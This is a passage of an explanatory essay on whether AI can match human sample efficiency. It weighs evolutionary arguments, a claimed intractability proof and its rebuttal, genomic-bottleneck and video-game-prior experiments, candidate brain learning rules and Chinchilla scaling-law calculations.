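Evidence from distantly related species can get around this problem, because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors evolved whatever human intelligence requires. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and the line that led to elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of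 a tube, without having been trained to do it. Solving a new problem with so little practice is a modest example of sample efficiency in an animal only distantly related to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopus or crow brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program is hard to adapt to other tasks. All these animals also inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and may have taken great luck, and none of them learned to talk. Convergent evolution is therefore evidence about the step from the first nervous systems to clever animals, but not about the step from clever animals to people, which includes the ability to learn a language from a few million words.

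The dates of evolution give some information about this later stretch. Suppose that intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that complete n such steps before time runs out, the share that finish by time t is:

share = (t ÷ T)ⁿ

where T is the length of the habitable period. If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, people arrived 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have finished this early. With 20 steps the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. So a long series of lucky accidents is unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

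But the dates only limit how many hard steps there were and don't show how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines people with one hour to pick five locks. If we hear only from those who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years will seem to have taken 20 minutes or less, about the same as one that would normally take an hour. The dates would therefore look the same even if human-like learning were the one very hard step of the last 6 million years.

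Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. They add that even if intelligence was fairly easy for evolution to produce, fossils can't show that it is fairly easy for engineers. Repeating evolution on computers isn't practical, since by their estimate even another century of steadily improving chips wouldn't supply enough computing power without very large reductions in the amount needed. The argument therefore depends on how clever engineers are, and they point out that someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

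### A claimed proof that learning can't get there

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that the search must fail in practice. They grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so they assume that a suitable program exists. Their claim is that no method of learning from data could find it in a realistic amount of time. If they were right, $100 trillion wouldn't be nearly enough.

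They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a perfect source, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

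Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. She doesn't have to produce such a program on every attempt.

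This task is intractable, according to the theorem. A tractable method takes time that grows as some fixed power of n. If the time grows as n³, for example, doubling the length of the situations makes the work take eight times as long. If it grows as 2ⁿ, going from 50 bits to 100 makes the work take about 10¹⁵ times as long, and no research budget could cover the computing for much longer situations.

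The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this puzzle is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. They apply it to the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beats chance, the labels are predictable, and if repeated attempts all fail, they almost certainly aren't. Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, but no quick solution exists, so her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks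 human-like.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof tests it on labelled strings from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Some of these sources produce their labels with a cryptographic code designed to look random. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail completely on those strings, in which case the proof doesn't reach a contradiction.

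Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, for instance, so a learner can rule out most conceivable patterns before it sees any data. The proof ignores this structure. Guerzhoy shows that if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same proof would imply that no computer can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

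One way to repair the proof might be to note that people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a cryptographic code. Guerzhoy replies that the data could include the intermediate steps written on the paper, which may make the procedure much easier to learn. Leaving them out would make the task artificial, like predicting coded messages without seeing the key. He adds that any repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for learners whose priors suit the task. For example, the image networks of 2012 succeeded partly because their design suited the structure of natural images.

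Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof. Children are a further reason to doubt its conclusion, because they too learn human behaviour largely from examples of it. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children are born with strong priors. But that would concede that a learner with the right priors can do what the theorem seems to rule out, and the question would become whether engineers can find priors that good. Guerzhoy allows that they may never find them, and claims only that no one has proved they can't.

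Studying the brain is one way to look for those priors, but it isn't guaranteed to work either. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that explaining the mind in terms of the brain could be impossible under certain conditions, even if the mind is entirely physical. In that case, researchers might have to find an efficient learner by trial and error, without understanding how the brain learns.

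There is also an existence proof for neural networks, and it has the same limitation. Mathematicians showed decades ago that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as anyone wants. The whole difficulty of sample efficiency is finding the right parameters from a limited amount of data, and, as Landgrebe and Smith point out, the proof doesn't show whether training will do that.

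### Birds and the Sun

Engineers have tried to match nature before. The birds in Lambert's comparison showed that flight was possible, and powered flight arrived in 1903 and soon became useful. The Sun showed that fusing hydrogen releases enormous amounts of energy, but fusion power is still in development.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an argument about flying machines in the late 1800s. A sceptic says that birds soar for miles without flapping and steer without crashing, and that nobody knows how. An optimist says that what matters is an engine's power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures for historical engines, and the figures support the optimist. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this ratio, when much about how birds fly was still unknown.

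He concludes that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce intricate, economical designs even where a crude one would serve human purposes. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth harder, so natural selection strongly favoured economy, but an engineer with a data centre doesn't face the same constraints.

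Kokotajlo applies this to sample efficiency. He argues that powerful AI could be near even though people learn from less data, just as aeroplanes fly despite using much more energy than birds. A sceptic has to show both that powerful AI needs human-like sample efficiency and that researchers won't find it soon. For the first, he suggests, a sceptic could argue that a slow learner in charge of a company might make many expensive mistakes, and that the world would have changed by the time it had enough experience. For the second, the sceptic could point out that researchers have worked on the problem for decades and that larger networks become more efficient too slowly to catch up. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed the energy efficiency of birds, or that controlling them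 would take much longer than it did.

These two examples from 1895 have opposite implications for sample efficiency. Engineers had to solve flight control, and they did so quickly, but aeroplanes succeeded without matching birds' energy efficiency. If sample efficiency is like flight control, machines will probably have it soon. AI could instead transform the world while still needing far more data than people, if sample efficiency is like energy efficiency, which is close to Lambert's view. We can't tell from the history of flight which comparison is right. Kokotajlo regards that history as weak evidence and would like to see a study of other attempts to match nature.

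Birds showed inventors that flight was possible, and also gave them ideas about how to achieve it. According to the online essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, the Wright brothers studied birds at length, tested models of lift in a wind tunnel and built a machine with wings. Kokotajlo thinks such insights determined who flew first but not in which decade. The brain could similarly suggest which designs to try. That would make the research cheaper, but we still wouldn't know its cost in advance.

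The Sun was much less useful as a model. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that fusion might power the stars, and American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. It took until December 2022 for a laboratory, the National Ignition Facility in California, to get more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. The reaction released about 3 megajoules, but the lasers drew roughly 300 from the grid, and no power station sells fusion electricity yet.

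The delay had a lot to do with how the Sun works. Its gravity holds the hot gas together, and its fusion is so slow that a cubic metre of the core produces less than 300 watts. It shines brightly only because it is enormous. A power station can't rely on gravity or enormous size, so researchers had to use different fuels and, in most designs, heat them to more than 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the centre of the Sun. The Sun proved that fusion works at the size of a star, but that was little help in building a reactor on Earth.

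The brain is more like a bird than the Sun in what it needs to run. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so efficient learning doesn't require anything on the scale of a star. This is a good reason to expect that a sample-efficient program would be affordable to run once someone had it, although silicon chips may need much more power than brain cells for the same work. But the process that produced the brain was enormous, as the Sun is. Evolution tested countless animals over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody could pay to repeat that. Birds showed that flight was possible and the Sun showed that fusion was, but fusion research has taken far longer and cost far more than inventing the airplane did. These are only two cases, both chosen because they are famous, so they give no reliable odds for matching the brain.

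### What "guarantee" can mean

The brain proves that a physical system can become as capable as an adult from as little data as a person gets, provided it starts with what a newborn has. This refutes any argument that implies no physical system could learn so efficiently. It doesn't quite prove that a computer could do the same, but the arguments that a computer couldn't are weak, and most of them would still allow some other kind of machine to do it.

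The brain's existence doesn't guarantee that people will succeed in building AI that matches its sample efficiency, or that they can do it for a particular sum. It doesn't support Lambert's $100 trillion figure either, since everything we know about the brain would be equally true if the research cost a thousandth as much.

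## Why do people learn from so little data?

The cost of matching human sample efficiency depends on what makes people so efficient. If it is a simple learning rule, one good idea and some small experiments might be enough to copy it. If it is thousands of instincts that natural selection adjusted over hundreds of millions of years, researchers may have to repeat much of that process. Scientists have proposed several explanations, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes.

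### What fits in a genome

A common reply to the lifetime comparison is that evolution was our pretraining. A newborn inherits priors, meaning things a learner assumes or knows before it sees any data. Priors reduce the data a learner needs by ruling out possibilities.

Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the human genome is too small to hold pretrained parameters. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, which is about right if each letter of DNA takes up a whole byte. But DNA has only four letters, and two bits are enough to tell them apart:

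3.1 billion letters × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The brain's wiring is vastly larger. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion synapses. It takes about 37 bits to say which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to:

100 trillion synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

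That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter of DNA described the brain. The parameters of Llama 3 70B would take up about 180 times the genome's capacity.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its genome has plenty of room to list every connection. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it can only hold rules for growing them. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" takes a few words and can wire a network of any size, though only a simple one.

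Zador argues that most animal behaviour is inborn. Spiders can hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He describes evolution as an outer loop and learning within a lifetime as an inner loop nested inside it. A network that starts from random parameters has to acquire through training what an animal gets from both loops.

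People fit this picture less well than spiders do. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) points out that a human baby can't crawl for its first 5,000 hours and asks where its informative priors are. Zador himself calls people an outlier because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. If people inherit something that saves data, it is probably more a readiness to learn particular skills than a set of finished ones. For example, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they still have to learn to recognize individuals.

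Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They paired a large network with a much smaller one that acts as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its connection strengths, used the small one to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle.

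Researchers compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits from 636,010 parameters to 1,973, a 322-fold reduction. The network rebuilt from those 1,973 parameters recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. So a small genome can encode a skill that takes a much larger network to perform, although a 322-fold reduction is far smaller than a 600,000-fold one.

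The rebuilt networks started well but didn't learn any faster than networks with random parameters. In a harder test with colour photographs, they started ahead and then improved along the same curve. A network bred on digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothing. There were some gains when the new task shared basic visual features with the old one. In *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a later column in The Transmitter, Zador suggests that the bottleneck could let networks learn from far less data. The experiment gives only limited support for that, because it mainly showed a head start rather than faster learning.

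The "newborn" network in the digit experiment got its head start from five million viewings of digits, over 500 cycles of 10,000 images each. In a discussion of the essay *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, one commenter estimated the equivalent computation for evolution at 10⁴² FLOP or more. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, replied that engineers should take learning within one lifetime as their example, and that it needs quite modest computation. He is right if engineers can work out what evolution built in without repeating evolution.

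### Taking a player's knowledge away

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Players were told to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but had to work out the goal themselves. The researchers then disguised parts of the game without changing its underlying structure or shortest solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

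| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures mislead, with coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
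| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All of the visual cues masked together | About 20 minutes |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but more general assumptions helped more. People assume that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the last version, players could rely on neither assumption. They moved almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with three in the original. Many gave up before the end, so the true slowdown may be greater than elevenfold.

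Dubey and colleagues also tested a program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to the program, which had no such knowledge to begin with. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network was designed on the assumption that they do.

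People remained far ahead of the program even without some of their cues. They finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses and needed 6,500 after the researchers redrew it, while the program took about 4 million both times. Redrawing the game cut the gap from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The remaining gap isn't necessarily due to a better learning method, because players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves found the game extremely hard to finish, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

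The results don't show whether people inherit this knowledge or learn it. Infants of two months already seem to expect objects to hold together, and they begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They learn to recognise particular objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. The assumptions that appear earliest mattered most in the game, which fits either inheritance or very early learning. People do have to learn about keys and doors, however, and what players picked up in childhood counts as data in the lifetime comparison. The experiment therefore mostly explains why people learn new skills quickly.

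Strong priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random came across hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much.

### Giving a program human concepts

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the opposite experiment by supplying the knowledge. Their program, EMPA, receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that contact between two given kinds always has the same effect (such as one pushing or destroying the other), and that the game ends when no objects of a certain kind remain.

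Within those assumptions, EMPA looks for the rules that best explain what it has seen:

P(rules | events) ∝ P(events | rules) × P(rules)

EMPA starts by treating all sets of rules as equally likely. If its character dies on touching a red block, every set of rules that makes red blocks harmless becomes very unlikely, so EMPA avoids red blocks from then on. It also makes long plans just to touch kinds of object it hasn't touched yet.

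With ten kinds of object, these assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. That is about 2¹²⁵, so 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no observations could in principle identify the right one, whereas a network with 70 billion parameters has 1.1 trillion bits to set. The assumptions themselves take up very little space, so although Patel's calculation rules out inherited parameters, it does not rule out inherited assumptions, which can greatly reduce the data needed.

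Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, all drawn in plain coloured blocks. They scored each player on how many levels it completed and how few actions it took. EMPA came within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a well-known program without these concepts, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, people and EMPA finished all the levels within 500 actions, while Double DQN had not reached the fifth level after a million actions.

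The comparison favours EMPA because the researchers wrote its concepts in the same language that defines the games, so the true rules were always among the possibilities it considered. They say they don't yet know whether the approach would work where the concepts match the environment less closely. A small university team could write down the concepts for simple two-dimensional games, but nobody knows how to list everything a teenager assumes about a road. Sutton also warns against this kind of hand-coding in "The Bitter Lesson".

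A system can instead learn its priors from data, as language models do in pretraining. This helps explain why the models in Han and McClelland's experiment needed fewer passes than people to learn eight statements from a prompt. But Patel reasonably asks why, even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for evolution, a pretrained model still needs so much more data than an educated person to learn each further skill. Priors alone don't explain this. Part of the answer may be how models turn new examples into lasting changes, since the same models learned more slowly than people when the researchers fine-tuned them.

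### Built-in rewards

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks AI researchers have neglected what the brain is trained to do. He explained this in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Pretraining adjusts a language model to reduce one simple loss. Marblestone has what he calls a hunch that the brain has many losses, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages. Together they would work as a curriculum, directing a child's learning to what matters at each stage.

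He relies on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and generates rewards. When something small and dark skitters towards a child, a crude inborn detector makes the child flinch. Another part of the brain then learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before it, which may include the word "spider". Later, someone only has to mention a spider on the child's back to trigger the same reaction. Learning thus extends the inborn reaction to situations that no ancestor ever met.

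This arrangement would fit through the genomic bottleneck. Patel notes that a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a thousand would take up little space. Maps of cell types in mouse brains also provide some evidence for the arrangement. The steering regions contain many more kinds of cell than the cortex, which repeats a limited set. Marblestone thinks each kind helps to wire up a particular instinct. The maps suggest that the genome specifies the steering regions in more detail than the cortex, but they don't show that this detail makes learning efficient, and mice have it too.

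Curiosity provides better evidence that rewards matter. A curiosity reward gives a program points for reaching situations it failed to predict. The program that finished the small game in about 4 million actions had this reward, while a standard program without it didn't come close to finishing after 10 million. This supports the idea that a well-chosen reward saves data. But the curiosity reward is generic and easy to write, so the result doesn't show that anyone needs the full set of human rewards.

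Marblestone thinks a powerful learner could do without most human drives. It might need curiosity and some interest in others, and perhaps less if it has already learned from text, since language models learned to talk without making eye contact with a parent. In his account, Byrnes wants to understand the Steering Subsystem mainly so that people can build AI with something like human social instincts. To explain sample efficiency, Byrnes puts more weight on the learning algorithm. He thinks researchers have yet to discover the brain's kind of reinforcement learning, in which planning with a world model is central.

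To find out what the brain rewards, Marblestone would map the wiring of a whole mouse brain, the human Steering Subsystem and the brains of several other mammals. He estimates that real progress would cost hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars. Even $5 billion is only 1/20,000 of Lambert's $100 trillion. But the money would buy a wiring diagram, and researchers would still have to work out what the wiring does and whether any of it helps a machine.

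### The learning rule

During training, software has to work out which way to shift each parameter. It uses backpropagation, which starts from the error and works backwards through the network, multiplying the effects along the way:

effect of a parameter on the loss = (parameter → neuron) × (neuron → output) × (output → loss)

If those three effects are 2, 3 and 0.5, their product is 3, so a small increase in the parameter raises the loss by three times as much, and the software lowers the parameter. In a real network, the calculation adds up such products over every path from the parameter to the output, so it requires the strengths of the connections further along.

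A synapse doesn't seem to have that information. It can respond to the two cells it joins and to chemical signals that spread through the area. Many researchers therefore think the brain either approximates backpropagation or uses some other rule. If the brain's rule got more out of each experience, that could explain why people need so little data.

Candidate learning rules for the brain go back to 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two cells grows stronger when both are active together. In some later proposals, such as equilibrium propagation, the whole network settles into a stable state before each connection adjusts itself using local signals. Brain cells can all settle at once, but a standard chip needs another pass through the network for each step towards the stable state, so the method takes more computing per example. These rules get around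 limits on brain cells that don't apply to chips, since a computer can read and change any parameter directly.

According to Gwern, every biologically plausible learning rule so far has at best roughly matched backpropagation. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, as saying that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us." Gwern also doubts that people have a special brain design, because the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain and the search for major new human mutations has failed. His own proposal, which he rates as unlikely to be right, relies on the brain's size.

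His argument counts against a learning trick that only humans have, but mammals could still share one. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse brain lacks. A shared trick would be cheaper to find, because researchers could study the mouse brain, which is about a thousand times smaller than the human brain.

Marblestone suggests that any area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, not only what comes next. An experience with ten features can be divided into a known part and a missing part in 1,022 ways, so a single experience would provide many prediction exercises. These overlap heavily, so learning wouldn't be 1,022 times more efficient. When Patel asked whether engineers could get the same effect by training ordinary models to fill in any gap, Marblestone said that might work, though others think the brain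 needs a different algorithm.

A better learning rule would cost little to copy, since it might take only a page of code and researchers could try it on small networks first. But researchers have proposed brain-like rules for more than 75 years without finding a better one, which suggests that such a rule is hard to find or that the brain's advantage comes from something else.

### Choosing what to learn

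People can choose what to find out next, which a model in pretraining can't. In theory, choosing can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the answer to some question changes from no to yes. After n random examples, the width of the range that could contain the point is roughly proportional to 1/n. A learner who always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so its width after n questions is 1/2ⁿ. Narrowing the range to a thousandth takes ten chosen questions, but a thousand or more random examples.

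EMPA's performance depended on its deliberate exploration. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced that exploration with random moves and changed nothing else, EMPA failed about as many games as Double DQN did. People explored these games much as EMPA did, heading directly for objects they hadn't touched yet.

Gwern doubts that active learning can explain the human advantage, because children often choose experiences that teach them little. They watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore a new game largely at random. As a boy, he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he found the sound funny. If he learned nothing in those weeks, he must have been even more sample-efficient the rest of the time.

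This is a good objection to active choice as an explanation of the lifetime gap. It applies less to adults learning a new skill, like the players that Tsividis and colleagues recruited. But good choices also depend on priors. Someone who asks about the middle of a range, for example, already knows that the answer changes only once across it. When Dubey and colleagues masked the visual cues, adults also explored almost at random. The savings from priors and active choice therefore overlap, so adding them together would count some of them twice.

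Machines can already explore efficiently in small worlds. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. Exploring is harder where trying something takes time or does damage, as it can when driving.

A related idea is that people understand the world because they can act on it with their bodies. Gwern replied that training on robot data had not improved performance on other tasks, and that robots had instead benefited from models trained on text and images.

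### Teaching and replay

People don't have to discover everything for themselves, because they can learn from other people's trials. Tsividis and colleagues note that people learn a game more efficiently by watching an experienced player or reading the instructions than by playing alone. In the interview, Patel mentions a kind of bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows a ten-step recipe, which people could have found only by trial and error over generations but a child can learn in an afternoon.

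Language models have read far more of this inherited knowledge than any person has, so access to it can't explain why they need more data. Teachers also notice a student's particular mistakes and correct them. Companies already pay experts billions of dollars a year to write examples and grading rules for models. This teaching is expensive because a model needs so many lessons, so better teaching is unlikely to be a cheap substitute for a model that needs fewer.

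Replay lets a learner use an experience more than once. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes how the brain might use dreams or quiet moments to turn slow, deliberate planning into fast habits. Engineers can copy this easily, and many game-playing programs already train on stored or simulated experience, though doing so requires extra computing.

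Gwern points out that artificial networks can replay data during ordinary training without needing anything like sleep. He favours the theory that sleep exists mainly to shrink synapses that have grown during the day, because strong synapses use more energy and make it easier to memorise than to generalise. He thinks dreams are optional, but improve sample efficiency further. If he is right, replay explains a small part of the human advantage, and machines already have most of what replay offers.

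### Short recipes and tuned instincts

Curiosity, replay and filling in gaps each take only a few lines of code, so they cost little to try. A short recipe can still be hard to find. If it takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million candidates, and researchers could test them all on small networks. If it takes 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰, and they would need theory or evidence from the brain to narrow the search.

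Searching for a tuned set of drives is expensive because testing each set means training a machine through a whole course of learning. The training has to be long because a drive that influences a child at two may not show its benefit until ten. Suppose a designer could include or leave out each of 30 possible drives. If each drive helped or hurt regardless of the others, 31 training runs would be enough to find the useful ones, with one run for each drive by itself and one with no drives. If the drives worked only in the right combination, there would be about a billion combinations to consider.

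*Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) reported that nobody had yet imitated evolution well enough to discover powerful network designs systematically. Researchers would need to find a successful set of drives only once, since they could copy it into every later machine. They may also need only a few of the drives, as Marblestone suspects. The search could take closer to 31 runs or closer to a billion, depending on how strongly human drives rely on one another, which nobody has measured.

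## Can larger models and more computing replace data?

Engineers might not need to find the brain's learning rule or its drives if larger models and more computing could make up for not having them. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger models reach a given loss with less data, so people might need less data simply because their networks are bigger. Patel rejects this explanation with a short calculation.

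### How much data an infinitely large model would save

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a scaling law to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model with unlimited data would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited data. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit, and the exponents a and b determine how fast each penalty shrinks. If b is 0.28, for example, doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about 18%.

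*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed most of the data from a published chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants fitted it poorly because their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

Patel's calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss that a given amount of computing can buy. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a company with a fixed budget that makes its model 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. The extra parameters reduce the size penalty by about a × 1%, and the missing text increases the data penalty by about b × 1%. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

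a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose the model has infinitely many parameters. Its size penalty is zero, so it can afford a larger data penalty and still have the same loss. If D′ is the number of tokens it needs, then:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

An infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data with the original exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, and about 7 times less with the corrected ones. Patel rounds the saving to a factor of 10 and says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. He is right about compute-optimal models, because A and B cancel out and the saving is the same at every scale.

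Many current models aren't compute-optimal, however. A small model is cheaper to run, so companies often train one on much more text than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the number of tokens per parameter for several well-known models, and the best ratio for a fixed training budget is about 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of about 1,875 for Llama 3 8B, the smaller sibling of Llama 3 70B. In such a model, most of the avoidable loss comes from its size, so infinite parameters would save more data. The corrected constants give these results:

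| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Data saved by infinite parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters) | 1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.4 times |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 7.4 times |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 33 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 170 times |

The figures for the Llama models are rough, because the constants come from another company's models and text. They still show that part of the lifetime gap is a business decision. By the same formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could match Llama 3 8B after training on 645 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, 23 times less text. An infinitely large model would need about 90 billion tokens.

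But 90 billion tokens is still more than 300 times the 280 million that a person encounters by age 18, and a model the size of the brain would do slightly worse than an infinitely large one. Patel puts people on a different scaling curve because of this 300-fold gap.

### Are people on a different curve?

The calculation holds loss fixed, but people and models with the same loss may not have the same skill. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people do. People still outperform it on almost everything else. A machine with human skills might therefore not need to predict text as well as Chinchilla does.

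The amount of data needed depends heavily on the target loss. With infinite parameters and the corrected constants, matching Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 takes about 190 billion tokens. A loss of 2.5 takes 3.4 billion, and a loss of 3.0 takes 750 million, which is less than three times the amount of language in a childhood. If human skill required a loss of only 3.0, size could explain most of the lifetime gap.

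Evidence from models suggests that networks of the present kind would have to predict text better than people do to reason as well as people. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that models with the same loss had about the same benchmark scores, even when they were trained in different ways. Models with losses above 3 score badly on easy tests. So if people predict text poorly but still reason well, they must be getting something from their data that these networks don't. That weakens Patel's arithmetic but supports his conclusion that people learn differently.

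Critics also object that the formula covers only a limited range. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the reconstructed data cover models with 57 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 245 million to 318 billion tokens, and each model was trained on its text only once. The amount of language in a childhood falls just inside the token range, but the brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters.

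The formula already fails for models that are large relative to their data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because their losses were far too high, some up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar amounts of computing. They couldn't explain why. A brain with 280 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses has about 0.000003 tokens per synapse. The five runs suggest that ordinary training at that ratio would do worse than the formula predicts.

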